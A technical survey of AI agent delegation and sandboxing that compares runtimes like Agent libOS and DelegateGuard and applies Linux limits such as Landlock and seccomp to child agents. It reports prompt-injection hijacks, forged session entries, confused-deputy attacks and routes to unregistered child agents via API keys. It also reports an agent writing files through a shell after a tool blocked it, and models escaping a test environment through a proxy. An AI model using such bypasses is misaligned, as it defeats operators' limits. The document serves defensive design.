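L3M's theorem about spawning relates the child's record to the grant that L3M looked up, so it doesn't cover a revocation that arrives after the lookup. AgentCap compares a child's permissions with a snapshot of the parent's limits taken at delegation. This comparison can confirm that the delegation was proper at the time, but the snapshot doesn't reflect later cuts to the parent's limits, so AgentCap also checks every link in the delegation chain for revocations each time it verifies a token.

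A runtime can also crash between checking a child and starting it, so it records the child before starting it. A crash between those two steps leaves a record of a child that never ran, whereas the opposite order could leave a child running with no record. L3M stores the record of every action before starting the action.

After a crash, the runtime must decide what to do with the budget reserved for the child. Agent libOS has a cautious rule for operations that leave the runtime, and it suits spawning too. The runtime releases the reservation if it can establish that the operation never began, and treats the budget as spent if it can't tell. The parent may lose some tokens this way, but two children can't spend the same ones.

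### Refusing or trimming

When a request exceeds the ceiling, the runtime can keep the child within it by either refusing the request or trimming it. `grant_restrict_le` proves this for trimming. The objections to trimming concern what the parent then assumes about the child's authority.

Suppose the coding agent may contact the library's website but not the public registry where new packages appear, and it asks for a version checker with access to both. A runtime that trims the request would start a child with access to the website alone. If the child finds an out-of-date release number there and reports it, the coding agent has no reason to suspect that the child never checked the registry. Trimming a budget can be worse, because a child that needs 300,000 tokens and gets 40,000 may use them all and return nothing.

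Trimming also encourages a parent to ask for too much. A parent that requests every permission for every child will always receive a full copy of its own grant, so it never has to work out what the child needs. Under refusal, a parent can still pass on its full grant, but it has to list what it is handing over. An oversized request is also worth knowing about, since an agent that tries to pass on a database password it never had is either faulty or hijacked. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao classify such a request as malformed, which is stronger than denying it.

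Convenience is a fair argument for trimming. A team's standard "reviewer" role may include a shell, for example. If the runtime refuses instead of trimming, a parent without a shell can't start a reviewer until somebody writes a second version of the role. Each refusal also requires at least one more model call, and the model may not have enough information about its limits to get the next request right. Trimming is clearly the better choice when a runtime restores an agent from a saved state, because the old permissions only record what the agent once had, and refusing over a single expired entry would lose the agent's work.

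When a model writes the request, refusal seems the better default, particularly if the error message includes the largest grant that would have passed. The parent can then request that grant, knowing what the child will lack, or do the work another way. The parent learns only its own limits from the message.

A child sometimes needs a capability that its parent lacks. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, the system then obtains a new grant from an independent authority instead of treating the capability as delegated by the parent. In the web shop, that authority would be the developer, who can give the version checker access to the registry without giving the coding agent the same access.

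## How is the ceiling kept while the child runs?

The runtime approves the version checker at ten o'clock. By noon, the developer may have withdrawn the coding agent's internet access, the version checker may have loaded a package of extra tools, and the runtime may have restarted it after a crash from a copy saved at half past ten. The check at spawn compared the two grants as they stood at ten, so it doesn't cover these changes. To keep the ceiling, the runtime has to check every action the child attempts against the authority the child has at that moment.

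### Six conditions for each action

The runtime in *Agent libOS* carries out an agent's request only if six conditions hold at the same time.

| Condition | How it could fail in the web shop |
|---|---|
| The agent is live | The runtime has already stopped the version checker |
| The agent has a capability for this operation on this resource | The version checker asks to read the settings file |
| The task's ceiling allows the operation | The coding agent may publish packages in general, but this job is only to upgrade the payment library |
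| A fixed policy or a person approves | The developer wants to confirm each upload, and says no to this one |
| The budget covers the cost | The call may need 20,000 tokens and 5,000 are left |
| The request goes through a typed operation, runtime code written for one kind of action | The child sends a free-form Git command instead of using one of the Git operations on offer |

The task ceiling is separate from the limit that a parent's grant sets. The host's operator writes it for one job, and each child inherits it unchanged or narrower. The ceiling is optional, and without one, Agent libOS only records what the agent had at launch. That record doesn't limit what the operator grants later.

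An operation must meet every condition. Even if a hijacked child persuades the developer to click "approve", the click doesn't give the child a capability it lacks. If the developer approves an hour after the child asked, the runtime goes back to the start of the operation and rechecks the agent, the resource, the exact arguments and the state of the target.

New tools can't bypass the check either. In Agent libOS, an agent can load a skill (a package of instructions and tools) or write a tool of its own while it runs. The tool's description then appears in the model's input, so the model can try to call it. But the tool has to use the same typed operations as everything else, and a tool that the agent wrote can reach the runtime only through a call that leads to those operations. If the version checker loads a skill with a tool for publishing packages, its model may well call the tool, but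 the runtime will refuse. Tools on remote servers can also change while keeping the same name, so the runtime compares a fingerprint of the server's registered description just before each call and rejects permissions granted for an older version.

### Restarting a child from a saved copy

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, including the authority the agent had at the time. When Agent libOS starts a new agent from a checkpoint, it limits the new agent's authority to the intersection of the saved authority, the original agent's current authority, and any task ceiling that applies.

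Suppose the runtime saves the version checker at 10:30, when the child may read `package.json`, contact the library's website and upload one report. At 11:00 the developer revokes access to the website, and at 11:15 adds permission to read a folder of tests. A copy started from the save at noon may only read `package.json`. It can't contact the website because the original has lost that permission, and it can't read the tests because the saved version didn't have permission to. The runtime also drops any permission with a limited number of uses, since otherwise the original and the copy could each upload a report. It discards requests still pending when the child was saved, so an upload the child requested at 10:29 isn't sent at noon.

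*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. When a user resumes a saved session, none of them restores the old permission mode, the setting that decides what the agent may do without asking. But all three load the saved conversation without checking where its entries came from. In all eight runs with each product, a forged entry in the right format reached the model as a user message. A restored child can therefore have properly reduced permissions and still start work under an attacker's instructions.

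### What the tests of Agent libOS measure

The main tests of Agent libOS are 33 tasks in which a fixed script replaces the model. Each task lists the effects the runtime should allow and those it should prevent. The author also ran the same scripts against weakened versions and simpler designs.

| Version | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects carried out | Permitted requests refused | Tasks with no safety failure |
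|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 | 33 of 33 |
| Authority not reduced when an agent forks | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 | 32 of 33 |
| Agents' stored data not kept apart | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 | 31 of 33 |
| Simple wrapper around the tools | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 | 13 of 33 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 | 13 of 33 |

The full runtime also completed all 33 tasks, but the totals overstate how much the suite tested the ceiling. Forking starts a child as a copy of its parent, and the runtime then reduces the copy's authority. When the author switched off that reduction, only one more effect got through, in one task.

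Because the requests are scripted, the tests don't measure how often a model would make a dangerous request, or whether it could find a sequence of permitted requests that does harm. The two wrappers omit parts of the runtime by design, so their poor scores aren't evidence about any real product. *Agent libOS* also reports 12 runs of longer workflows with a real model, all safe and successful. Those runs used one model in one configuration, and a system that fails 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12.

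The paper also declares an exception to its own rule. Before the runtime has established an agent's authority for a Git operation, trusted code may make a read-only inspection of the repository and return fingerprints and some information about data flow. If the runtime then admits the operation, it repeats the inspection under the full check. Strictly, this breaks the requirement that a reference monitor check every access. The gap is narrow, and much smaller than the one left by the shell commands a runtime permits, because the agent can't choose what the trusted code does and that code can't change anything.

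### Cancelling a parent's authority

If the developer cancels the coding agent's job while the version checker is queued, the checker may still run ten minutes later with its own grant intact. Tran-Truong and colleagues call any action it takes then revocation replay. Their monitor, DelegateGuard, prevents it with a table of capabilities. Each entry records the holder, what the capability covers, the capability it came from, how many further delegations remain and whether anyone has revoked it.

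When an agent asks to send data somewhere, the monitor finds the entry and confirms that the agent is its holder. It compares the request with the entry on each axis. Then it follows the links from parent to parent, up to the user's grant, and refuses the request if anyone has revoked an entry along the way. Revoking a capability also marks everything below it, so the version checker's next request fails even if nobody remembered it was still running.

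To test this, Tran-Truong and colleagues cancelled the parent's task in five workflows, then had the child attempt the transmission it had been assigned. An ordinary allowlist, a fixed list of permitted destinations, allowed all five because the destination was still on the list. DelegateGuard blocked all five. Any monitor that follows the parent links correctly would do the same, so the test confirms that the code does what its design requires.

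The tests with language models show more clearly why each action needs a check. Tran-Truong and colleagues gave planted instructions to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B asked for what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44 of 45, and DelegateGuard blocked all of those requests. In a second experiment, Qwen worked through longer conversations in which it saw each refusal and could try again. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it, and all 45 runs without an attack finished their task. In one workflow, the model responded to a refusal by requesting the same upload again. All nine leaks went out through a public code-review comment, which the grant covered because that task's results were supposed to go there.

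DelegateGuard can only be as strict as the grant at the top of the chain. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external address to that grant, as someone might for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 were the revocation replays, which the monitor refuses whatever destinations the grant contains.

The DelegateGuard prototype has no expiry times. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, by contrast, every capability must expire. The runtime keeps a record of the whole delegation chain, with the capabilities each party held when it delegated and how long they last. For each action it removes the expired capabilities from every link and keeps only those that all the links still share:

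K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ,

where K₀ is the unexpired part of the original grant and Kₙ is that of the agent now acting. This may look redundant, since each child's set already lies within its parent's. The reason it isn't redundant is that the links can expire at different times. Say the developer gives the coding agent access to the library's website for 60 minutes at noon, and at 12:50 the coding agent passes it on to the version checker, also for 60 minutes. The architecture forbids a child's duration from exceeding its parent's, and this one doesn't. On its own terms the child's access would last until 13:50. But the coding agent's access expires at 13:00, the website drops out of the intersection, and the child loses it too.

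The intersection handles revocation less well, because it uses the capabilities each agent held at the time of delegation. If the developer withdraws the coding agent's access at 12:55, the recorded set doesn't change and the version checker can keep using the website for another five minutes. The Five-Plane architecture lets the runtime add a narrowing step to a chain, but something has to find every affected chain and add the step. In DelegateGuard, the child's next request would fail. But DelegateGuard revokes whole capabilities, so to withdraw one website the developer would have to cancel a grant and issue a narrower one. A runtime would do best to have both revocation and short expiry times, so that access still ends when nobody remembers to revoke it.

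Speed is no reason to leave these checks out. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured one or two microseconds for each decision, and the implementation of the Five-Plane architecture took less than ten, whereas a call to a model usually takes seconds. (That implementation passed every trial of its attenuation rule, but nobody has yet tested the full architecture with live agents.)

### The confused deputy

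A child can also bypass a missing permission by getting an agent that has it to act on the child's behalf. Norman Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. A program uses its authority for a caller who has less, because it doesn't separate its own right to act from the caller's choice of what to act on.

In the web shop, the deputy is the coding agent. The hijacked summarising child can't contact any server, so it writes in its summary that the migration only works after the shop has registered at a certain address. The coding agent, which has permission to contact any server, follows the summary and registers the shop. The runtime checks that request against the coding agent's grant and allows it.

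The Five-Plane paper argues that its intersection rules prevent this, since a deputy can use only the authority that every member of the chain shares. That works when a parent passes a request to its child. In L3M, for example, an offline agent could ask its child to fetch a page after the child's grandparent had given it internet access. If the runtime evaluated the chain through the offline agent, the intersection would remove that access. But a summary passes from child to parent. When the coding agent acts on it, the chain runs from the developer to the coding agent and doesn't include the child that wrote the summary.

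A runtime could try to track whose text influenced each request. Agent libOS gives data an integrity level, which is roughly how far its source can be relied on. Data drawn from several sources takes the lowest level among them, and an operation can require a minimum level. Registering the shop could then require data that comes only from the developer. But a model draws on everything in its input at once, and the runtime never drops a label merely because the model seems to have ignored the labeled text. After reading one summary of a stranger's forum post, the coding agent would presumably be refused every operation with a high minimum, including the ones the developer wanted. DelegateGuard avoids this problem because it records which channel influenced a request but uses that record only for later audit, so it doesn't stop the deputy.

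Relying on the parent's judgement is no safer, because the parent's model may be unable to tell who is asking. Li and colleagues had a child write a false sender's name into its own report. Claude Code rewrote the forgery, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report so that the false name couldn't pass as a real one, but in Codex CLI the forged line looked exactly like a genuine one. The experiment didn't test whether the forgery would change the parent's behaviour.

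### Three open-source products

Cai and colleagues tested a product with few checks of this sort, version 3.13 of OpenClaw. They set out rules that a system of agents should obey and were able to break every one.

| Rule | What happened in OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| A child uses only the tools its role needs | A child with an unrelated job ran a disguised program and set it to start at each login |
| A child receives only the memory meant for it | A child spawned to tell jokes about history followed a keyword rule that the user had given the main agent, and read out a file |
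| Agents learn when shared information changes | The main agent recorded a file as safe although a child had overwritten it |
| Only its parent or the main agent may stop an agent | A child stopped its sibling when a chat message told it to |

By default, an OpenClaw child gets tools including file access, web browsing and every installed plugin. It lacks four session tools, including the one for starting new agents. Cai and colleagues had switched on command-line access for the experiments, so the first row of the table describes what children could do once a user had enabled it.

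Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and the failures recurred with all five. This is good evidence that switching models doesn't fix the problem. They don't say how many attempts each attack took, so the success rates are unknown.

Two other products, Hermes and Agent Zero, did somewhat better. Their children finish after one task and have no lasting chat session, so the attack on a sibling doesn't arise. Each child starts from a prompt written for its role instead of a copy of the parent's whole memory. But neither restricts tools by role at the time of use, and neither updates a running child when its parent learns something new. Hermes asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords, which makes misuse harder but leaves the decision to someone who may not understand the command. Cai and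 colleagues attribute the better results mainly to missing features, which a later version could add without adding checks.

None of the failures required a child to have more authority than its parent, so OpenClaw could have enforced the ceiling perfectly and still allowed all of them. It did not give each job a smaller grant or check that the child stayed within it.

The remedy that Cai and colleagues propose for tools is a registry that records each child's permissions at spawn and consults them at every action. Their theorem states that a child's access stays within the set registered for its role:

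Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)),

where b is the child, ρ(b) its role and τ(ρ(b)) the resources that role may use. The parent doesn't appear in it. Suppose the role of "reviewer" includes a shell and an agent without a shell spawns a reviewer. The new child satisfies the theorem and breaks the ceiling. Cai and colleagues do say that a parent may not grant what it doesn't hold, but they state this as an additional rule and the theorem doesn't cover it.

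The registry would also lock a child's permissions once the child is created. An attacker then couldn't enlarge them, but the developer couldn't revoke one without stopping the child. Cai and colleagues explain how the proposed fix for each attack would have blocked it, but they don't report building any of the fixes.

A model only outputs requests, so the check on whether a child may stop another process has to be at the operation in the runtime or the shell that ends the process. Cai and colleagues say that a check on "stop" commands wouldn't have been enough, because the child stopped its sibling through its own reasoning and not through a separate tool call. Even so, one of those operations must have ended the sibling's process.

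### Checked tools and unchecked shells

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues argue that coding agents in effect run everything in ring 0, a processor's most privileged mode, because whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user's account unless something at the edge stops it. In their experiments, the checks that existed were in individual tools.

For example, Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder even in bypass mode, where the product no longer asks for approval. A shell command in the same mode could write there in all three products. When Li and colleagues had a real model attempt the task in Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had blocked it. It needed no attacker's help, because it had a file to write and the shell could write it. Network access had the same gap. The web-fetching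 tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which machine they are about to contact, but a shell command that contacted an internal machine was not checked.

In their stricter modes, Claude Code asks the user before such a write, and Codex CLI has the operating system confine the command. Bypass mode is worse, but a developer is likely to choose it for a long unattended job.

Li and colleagues also compared parents with their children, using three modes of each product and five runs of each combination. In all 45 runs, the child could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. The ceiling therefore held in every run, but no child had less of this access than its parent. (Five runs without an exception are weak evidence about any one combination. By the authors' own estimate, the true rate could be as low as 57%.)

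Better runtimes have this problem too. *Agent libOS* acknowledges that a shell or program it has authorised can use the host's authority outside the typed operations, and recommends stronger isolation for anyone who can't accept that. Tran-Truong and colleagues require a separate restriction on the network so that a child can't open a connection without going through the monitor.

### A child the runtime never registered

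An agent with a shell may be able to create a child without asking the runtime. Model providers respond to any program that sends a valid API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer. If an agent has a shell, a network connection and such a key, it can start a program that sends a task to a model, runs the commands in the reply and sends back the results. That program is a child agent, but the runtime records only the shell command that started it.

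An unregistered child hasn't gone through any of the eight steps at spawn and has no grant to compare with its parent's. It can do whatever its process can do, which may be everything the user account can. Its tokens appear on the provider's bill but don't reduce the parent's budget. If the developer revokes the parent's grant, a monitor like DelegateGuard misses this child because it marks only the descendants in its table. Withholding the spawning tool, as OpenClaw does with its children, doesn't prevent an agent that still has the shell from starting unregistered children.

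Such a child can exist without an attacker. A developer can start many coding agents with a single command and a task, as Li and colleagues did with all of theirs, and a parent agent may use the same command because it is convenient. The key may also be available for an innocent reason, for instance because the web shop has its own chatbot.

None of the studies above involved starting an unregistered child, so how often agents do this is unknown. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that agents could get what they need to do it. In all three products, one process could read the environment variables of another process under the same user account, and programs commonly keep API keys there. When they asked a real model to read out such a secret, it printed the secret in five of five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code, but masked it every time in Gemini CLI. Stopping a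 process can also be unreliable. Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running.

Keeping the key away from the agent helps. For their experiments, Li and colleagues put a relay between each product and the model, so the key stayed outside the container where the agent ran. But a program inside the container may be able to use the relay as the agent does. To keep the ceiling, the relay would have to identify which agent made each call, count the call against that agent's budget, and refuse calls from anything the runtime hadn't registered.

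The surest remedy is to give the child no shell, and the summarising child doesn't need one. The coding agent needs one to run the shop's tests, so the operating system has to enforce its limits. The operating system can apply them to every process that a command starts, even those the runtime has no record of.

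## Which limits does the operating system pass down to every child process?

The runtime handles the coding agent's call to run `npm test` as one request, but the command may start dozens of programs, and one of them may be an agent that the runtime never registered. To open a file or a network connection, each program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, much as a model must make a tool call to the runtime. Linux keeps limits on system calls for each process (a running program) and copies them whenever the process starts another. An unregistered child on the same machine therefore starts with the limits of the shell that launched it.

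### Fork and exec

Linux starts a program in two steps. First, the `fork` call copies the current process. The copy runs under the same user account and has the same open handles, which are the numbers a process uses to refer to files and connections it has opened. The two processes also share their position in an open file, according to *fork(2)* in the Linux man-pages, so if one reads a line, the other continues from the next. Then the `exec` call replaces the copy's program with a new one, such as `npm`.

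A runtime can call `fork`, run its own trusted code in the copy to apply the limits, and then call `exec` with the agent's command, so the new program never runs without them.

But in ordinary Unix, a child process can gain more authority than its parent by calling `exec` on a program file marked to run with the authority of the file's owner instead of the caller's. `sudo`, which runs commands as the administrator, is marked this way. Linux 3.5 added a flag called `no_new_privs` to stop `exec` from granting this extra authority. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can set the flag, `fork` and `exec` preserve it, and nothing can unset it. With the flag set, `sudo` still starts, but without the administrator's authority.

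The flag only stops a process from gaining privileges through `exec`. A process that already has the administrator's privileges can still switch to another user account, and any process can accept an open handle that another process sends it. The flag also doesn't remove existing authority, so with no other limit, `npm test` could still delete everything in the developer's home folder.

### Filtering system calls

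Seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make. The process gives the kernel a small program, called a filter, which the kernel runs on every system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and its result determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error, kills the process or takes some other action. Child processes inherit these filters. A process can add filters if its existing ones allow it, but it can't remove any. If filters return different results, the kernel applies the strictest, so adding a filter can't expand access.

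A filter can't read the program's memory. When a program opens a file, it passes the address where the path is stored, so the filter can block all file opens but can't distinguish `docs` from the settings file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this limit as a protection. If filters did read the path, another part of the program could replace it after the check and before the kernel used it, the same kind of race that let three children overspend one budget. Filters can check numbers passed directly in the call without this problem. For instance, the first argument of the `socket` call is a number for the type of connection, so a filter can refuse internet connections and allow local ones.

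System call filters are easy to get wrong. Some processors accept system calls under more than one numbering scheme, and a filter that doesn't check which one is in use may allow a call it was meant to block. The Linux kernel documentation also warns against allowing `ptrace`, the call that debuggers use, because a debugger may be able to change a system call after the filter has run. It states that filtering "isn't a sandbox", because it reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach but leaves decisions about files and data to other tools.

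### Landlock's rules for files and ports

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, can apply different rules to `docs` and the settings file. A process can use it without the administrator's help (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The process writes a ruleset that lists kinds of access, such as reading, writing and running files, and adds rules that allow them in particular folders. Landlock refuses any listed kind of access that no rule allows. With one exception, it doesn't restrict kinds of access that the ruleset leaves out, so a ruleset that lists only writing doesn't stop the process from reading the whole disk.

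When the process enforces the ruleset on itself, the kernel adds it as a layer. All later descendants inherit the layer and can add more, but nothing can remove one. A process can open a file only if every layer allows it:

allowed = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ,

where Aᵢ is the access that layer i allows. The system's ordinary permissions must allow it too. This is the same intersection that a runtime takes when it trims a child's request to fit the parent's grant. A hijacked program can add a layer that allows the whole disk, but it gains nothing, because the earlier layers still apply.

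Linux permits 16 layers of limits. If every generation of agents adds one, the seventeenth can't add its own and has only the limits it inherited. The runtime should refuse to start that agent, since it would otherwise have all of its parent's access.

Landlock's network rules specify ports, not servers. The version checker is allowed to contact only the payment library's website, but a rule that opens port 443 for that site also lets the checker reach almost every other website, since they use the same port. Landlock also can't restrict some file operations, including changing a file's permissions and looking up its size and date.

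What Landlock can restrict depends on which version of it the kernel supports. Version 4 of the Landlock interface added control over TCP, which carries most web traffic, and version 10 added control over UDP, which programs use to look up web addresses. Salaün advises developers to use whatever the kernel supports, and the sample code continues without protection if Landlock is missing. That makes sense for a text editor that uses Landlock as an extra precaution. But a runtime that did the same would record a ceiling that nothing enforces, so it should refuse to run the command.

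### The bounding set

Linux divides the administrator's power into separate privileges, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. It calls these privileges "capabilities", which is another sense of the word. A process's bounding set limits which of these privileges it can gain through `exec`. A child process inherits its parent's bounding set, and a process that drops a privilege from its set can't put it back.

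The Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* gives a formula for the privileges a process has after `exec`. With shorter names, it is

new privileges = (F ∩ B) ∪ (I ∩ J) ∪ A.

The bounding set limits which privileges a process can gain from a program file that grants them to anyone who runs it. If a file grants the right to change network settings but the bounding set lacks that right, the process doesn't gain it from that grant. However, the bounding set doesn't limit privileges that are in both the process's inheritable set and the file's inheritable set. A process that still has the right in its inheritable set can therefore regain it by running a file that has it in the matching set. To prevent this, a runtime has to remove the privilege from both the bounding set and the process's inheritable set. Removing it from the inheritable set also removes it from the set of privileges that the process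 can pass on to ordinary programs.

The developer's ordinary account lacks the privilege a process needs to drop anything from its bounding set. For that account, `no_new_privs` is enough, because it makes `exec` ignore the privileges attached to files. The bounding set is more useful when the runtime runs as the administrator, as many do inside containers. Each program the runtime starts then gets everything in the bounding set, so the set acts as a ceiling on that program's privileges.

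An ordinary process can usually still create a user namespace, a separate area in which it has every privilege. Those privileges don't extend to the rest of the system, but they give the process access to more of the kernel's code, and so more chances to find a bug. Version 12 of the Landlock interface lets a ruleset forbid the creation of user namespaces.

### Running the shop's tests

The kernel applies limits to processes, but an agent is a conversation, and one runtime process may serve many conversations. When a registered child runs a command, the runtime starts it, so the command inherits the runtime's limits rather than the parent agent's. The runtime has to translate the child's grant into kernel rules for each command. An unregistered child inherits its parent's limits automatically because the parent's shell started it, but the kernel doesn't restrict it any further.

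A careful runtime could start `npm test` in five steps.

1. Fork, then close any handles the tests don't need and remove API keys from the environment variables.
2. Set `no_new_privs`.
3. Enforce a Landlock ruleset that allows reading and running programs in `/usr`, and reading and writing in the project folder.
4. Install a seccomp filter that refuses internet sockets and `ptrace`. It should also refuse `io_uring`, a newer interface that can open a socket without the usual call.
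5. Call `exec` with the command.

The filter comes after the other limits because it might block the calls that set them up. The coding agent's grant lets it contact any server, but the tests don't need to contact any, so the command that runs them gets less access than the agent.

| What a program started by `npm test` tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Edit the shop's source code | Landlock allows it |
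| Change the developer's login script, `~/.zshrc` | Landlock refuses, because no rule covers the file |
| Run a command with `sudo` | `sudo` starts without the administrator's authority |
| Send a file to a stranger's server | The filter refuses to open the connection |
| Start another agent | The agent starts with the same limits and can't contact a model provider directly |
| Edit `package.json` so that `npm test` runs a different program | Landlock allows it, and the new program gets the same limits |

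The last row solves a problem that comparing commands couldn't, because the kernel applies the same limits whatever `npm test` turns out to run.

If the coding agent runs another command that needs the internet, an unregistered child started by that command could contact a model provider, but it still couldn't write outside the project folder.

### What stays open

Landlock checks a file when a process opens it, so its rules don't apply to files that were already open. Suppose the runtime has its list of grants open for writing and doesn't close the handle before starting the tests. A test program could then change its own agent's grant, even though Landlock would never have let it open the file. And although a sandboxed process can't loosen its own rules, a process outside the sandbox can give it more access by sending it an open handle.

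Helper services are a bigger problem. A developer's computer may run Docker, a service that starts containers and often has administrator authority. If a test program can contact Docker, it can request a container with access to the whole disk. Docker isn't a descendant of the tests, so their limits don't apply to it, and it becomes another confused deputy. Programs usually reach such services through a UNIX socket, a local connection that looks like a file. Landlock can block connections to these sockets only in version 9 or later of its interface. Since version 6, it can also stop a program from signaling processes outside its sandbox, which includes killing them.

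A program can also leave instructions for something outside the sandbox to run later. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes this risk with hooks, which are commands that a coding agent's software runs automatically at certain moments. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, as do the commands that start MCP servers, programs that give agents extra tools. If the tests can edit the file that defines the hooks, they can choose a command that will run without their limits. NVIDIA therefore wants the sandbox to block all changes to these files, even inside the project and even if the user approves.

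Landlock rules can only grant access, and a rule for a folder covers everything in it, so the runtime can't allow access to the project folder and exclude one file. It would have to list every other file and folder, and the tests then couldn't create new files in the project's top-level folder. A container can handle this better by making the protected files read-only.

The kernel's limits also don't extend beyond its own machine. If a command can reach a cloud provider and has a valid key, it can rent a server and start an agent there. That agent isn't descended from any process on the developer's computer, so it inherits none of these limits.

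### Capsicum keeps only the handles

A handle left open by mistake can let a process get around a Landlock sandbox. In 2010, *Capsicum* described a system of the same name that Watson, Anderson and colleagues built for FreeBSD, a relative of Linux. A process can enter capability mode, which it can't leave and which all its descendants inherit. It can then no longer open a file by its full path or connect to a server by its address. It can reach files and connections only through handles it already has or that another process sends it.

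Suppose handle 4 refers to the `docs` folder. A program in capability mode can use it to open `migration.md`, but the kernel refuses `../settings` and any path that starts from the top of the disk. Each handle carries some of about 60 possible rights, and the program can make a copy with fewer, for example one that allows reading but not writing. The kernel accepts the copy only if its rights are a subset of the original's. This mechanism is very close to a capability ceiling, and it uses the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

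Watson and colleagues' system rejects every path that contains `..`, even one that would lead back into the permitted folder, because two programs working together could otherwise rearrange the folders during the check and get out.

Capsicum also helps with stopping children, which proved unreliable in Claude Code. A process can start a child through a special call that returns a handle to it, and closing the handle ends the child. (The exception is a group of processes that hold handles to each other.)

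Capsicum's drawback is that programs have to be written or adapted for it. Watson and colleagues needed about ten lines of code for `tcpdump`, a network tool, and about 100 for the Chromium browser. But the usual ways of starting programs depend on names that capability mode blocks, so `npm test` and the many programs it calls wouldn't run unchanged. Capsicum would suit a small program that reads `docs` for the summarising child. Landlock is more practical for a shell, because existing programs can keep using ordinary file names.

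### Why the runtime still has to check

Suppose the version checker is allowed to email its results only to the developer. To send an email, a program connects to a mail server and writes encrypted data to a socket. The server, port and system calls are the same whoever the recipient is. The recipient's address is inside the encrypted data, so no seccomp or Landlock rule can check it.

The kernel can limit a process's memory and processor time, but not how much money it spends or how many tokens it uses at a model provider. A request to pay £5 and one to pay £5,000 may differ by only three encrypted characters, which the kernel cannot read.

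The runtime can check the recipient or the amount if the child has to use a tool with a separate field for each. But a child that also has a shell, a network connection and the mail password can write a script that sends the email itself. So the runtime must check whether an email may go out, and the kernel must block ways around that check. The runtime should also keep the password outside the child's sandbox.

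A proxy, a program that forwards network requests, can enforce some of the runtime's limits. If it decrypts the traffic, it can allow the version checker to read pages on the library's website and refuse everything else. Many products put the proxy's address in an environment variable, but a program can ignore the variable and connect directly. The filter on `npm test` would prevent this by refusing internet sockets, while still allowing a local connection to a proxy.

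The proxy then becomes a target. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proxy was the only permitted way out of the environment, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder. An unknown flaw in the proxy let the models run their own code.

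### How strong are the sandboxes in use?

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a volunteer project that began in March 2026, rates how hard a limit is to get around, on a scale from 0 to 4 (georgebuilds, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*). The examples here come from a copy of the project's longer text (aliathiullah, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*).

| Score | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | Full network access |
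| 1 | Cooperative | The program can ignore the limit | A proxy address in an environment variable |
| 2 | Software-enforced | The program can't avoid the limit, but an operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic automatically |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | Nobody can loosen the limit while the program runs | Landlock or seccomp |
| 4 | Structural | What the program would need isn't there | A sandbox with no network device |

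The project scores seven areas separately, including files, the network and credentials. Claude Code scores 3 for both files and the network but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets in its environment. E2B, which runs each agent in its own virtual machine, scores 4 for isolation but only 1 for credentials. Georgebuilds says the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and calls this "a false sense of security".

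These scores are a rough guide. The project marks them as awaiting review, and the TechRadar article notes that nearly all come from product documentation rather than tests. They also measure how firmly a limit holds, not whether it is sensible. For example, a Landlock rule that allows the whole disk is as hard to remove as one that allows only `docs`. When users combine two products, the project takes the higher score in each area, which is too generous if some commands go through only one of them.

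Anthropic's documentation describes a sandbox runtime that enforces file and network limits through the operating system. Anthropic rates the runtime's isolation as good, with very little loss of speed. It rates the isolation of virtual machines as excellent if they are set up correctly, but says they are slower and harder to manage. It says the strength of container isolation depends on the setup. Codex CLI's stricter modes also rely on the operating system.

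NVIDIA's security team considers three controls mandatory for such agents: blocking connections to unapproved servers, blocking writes outside the project, and protecting configuration files. It wants the operating system to enforce such limits, not just the agent's own software. The team also recommends confining the whole development environment, including its hooks, and asking the user for approval each time an agent requests an exception.

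A higher score on the taxonomy's scale isn't always better for a ceiling that may change. If the developer withdraws the coding agent's access to a folder while a command is running, the runtime can't add a Landlock layer to that process from outside, so it has to stop the command and restart it with tighter rules. A proxy scores only 2 because an operator can change its rules, but that also lets the developer cut off a website immediately.

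## What does the check have to trust?

When the version checker asks to fetch a page, the runtime's decision is sound only if the comparison code works, the stored grant is the right one, the code that fetches the page does what the check approved, and nothing beneath the runtime interferes. These parts, along with the people who can issue grants or approve requests, make up the runtime's trusted computing base.

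### Where a child could get past its parent

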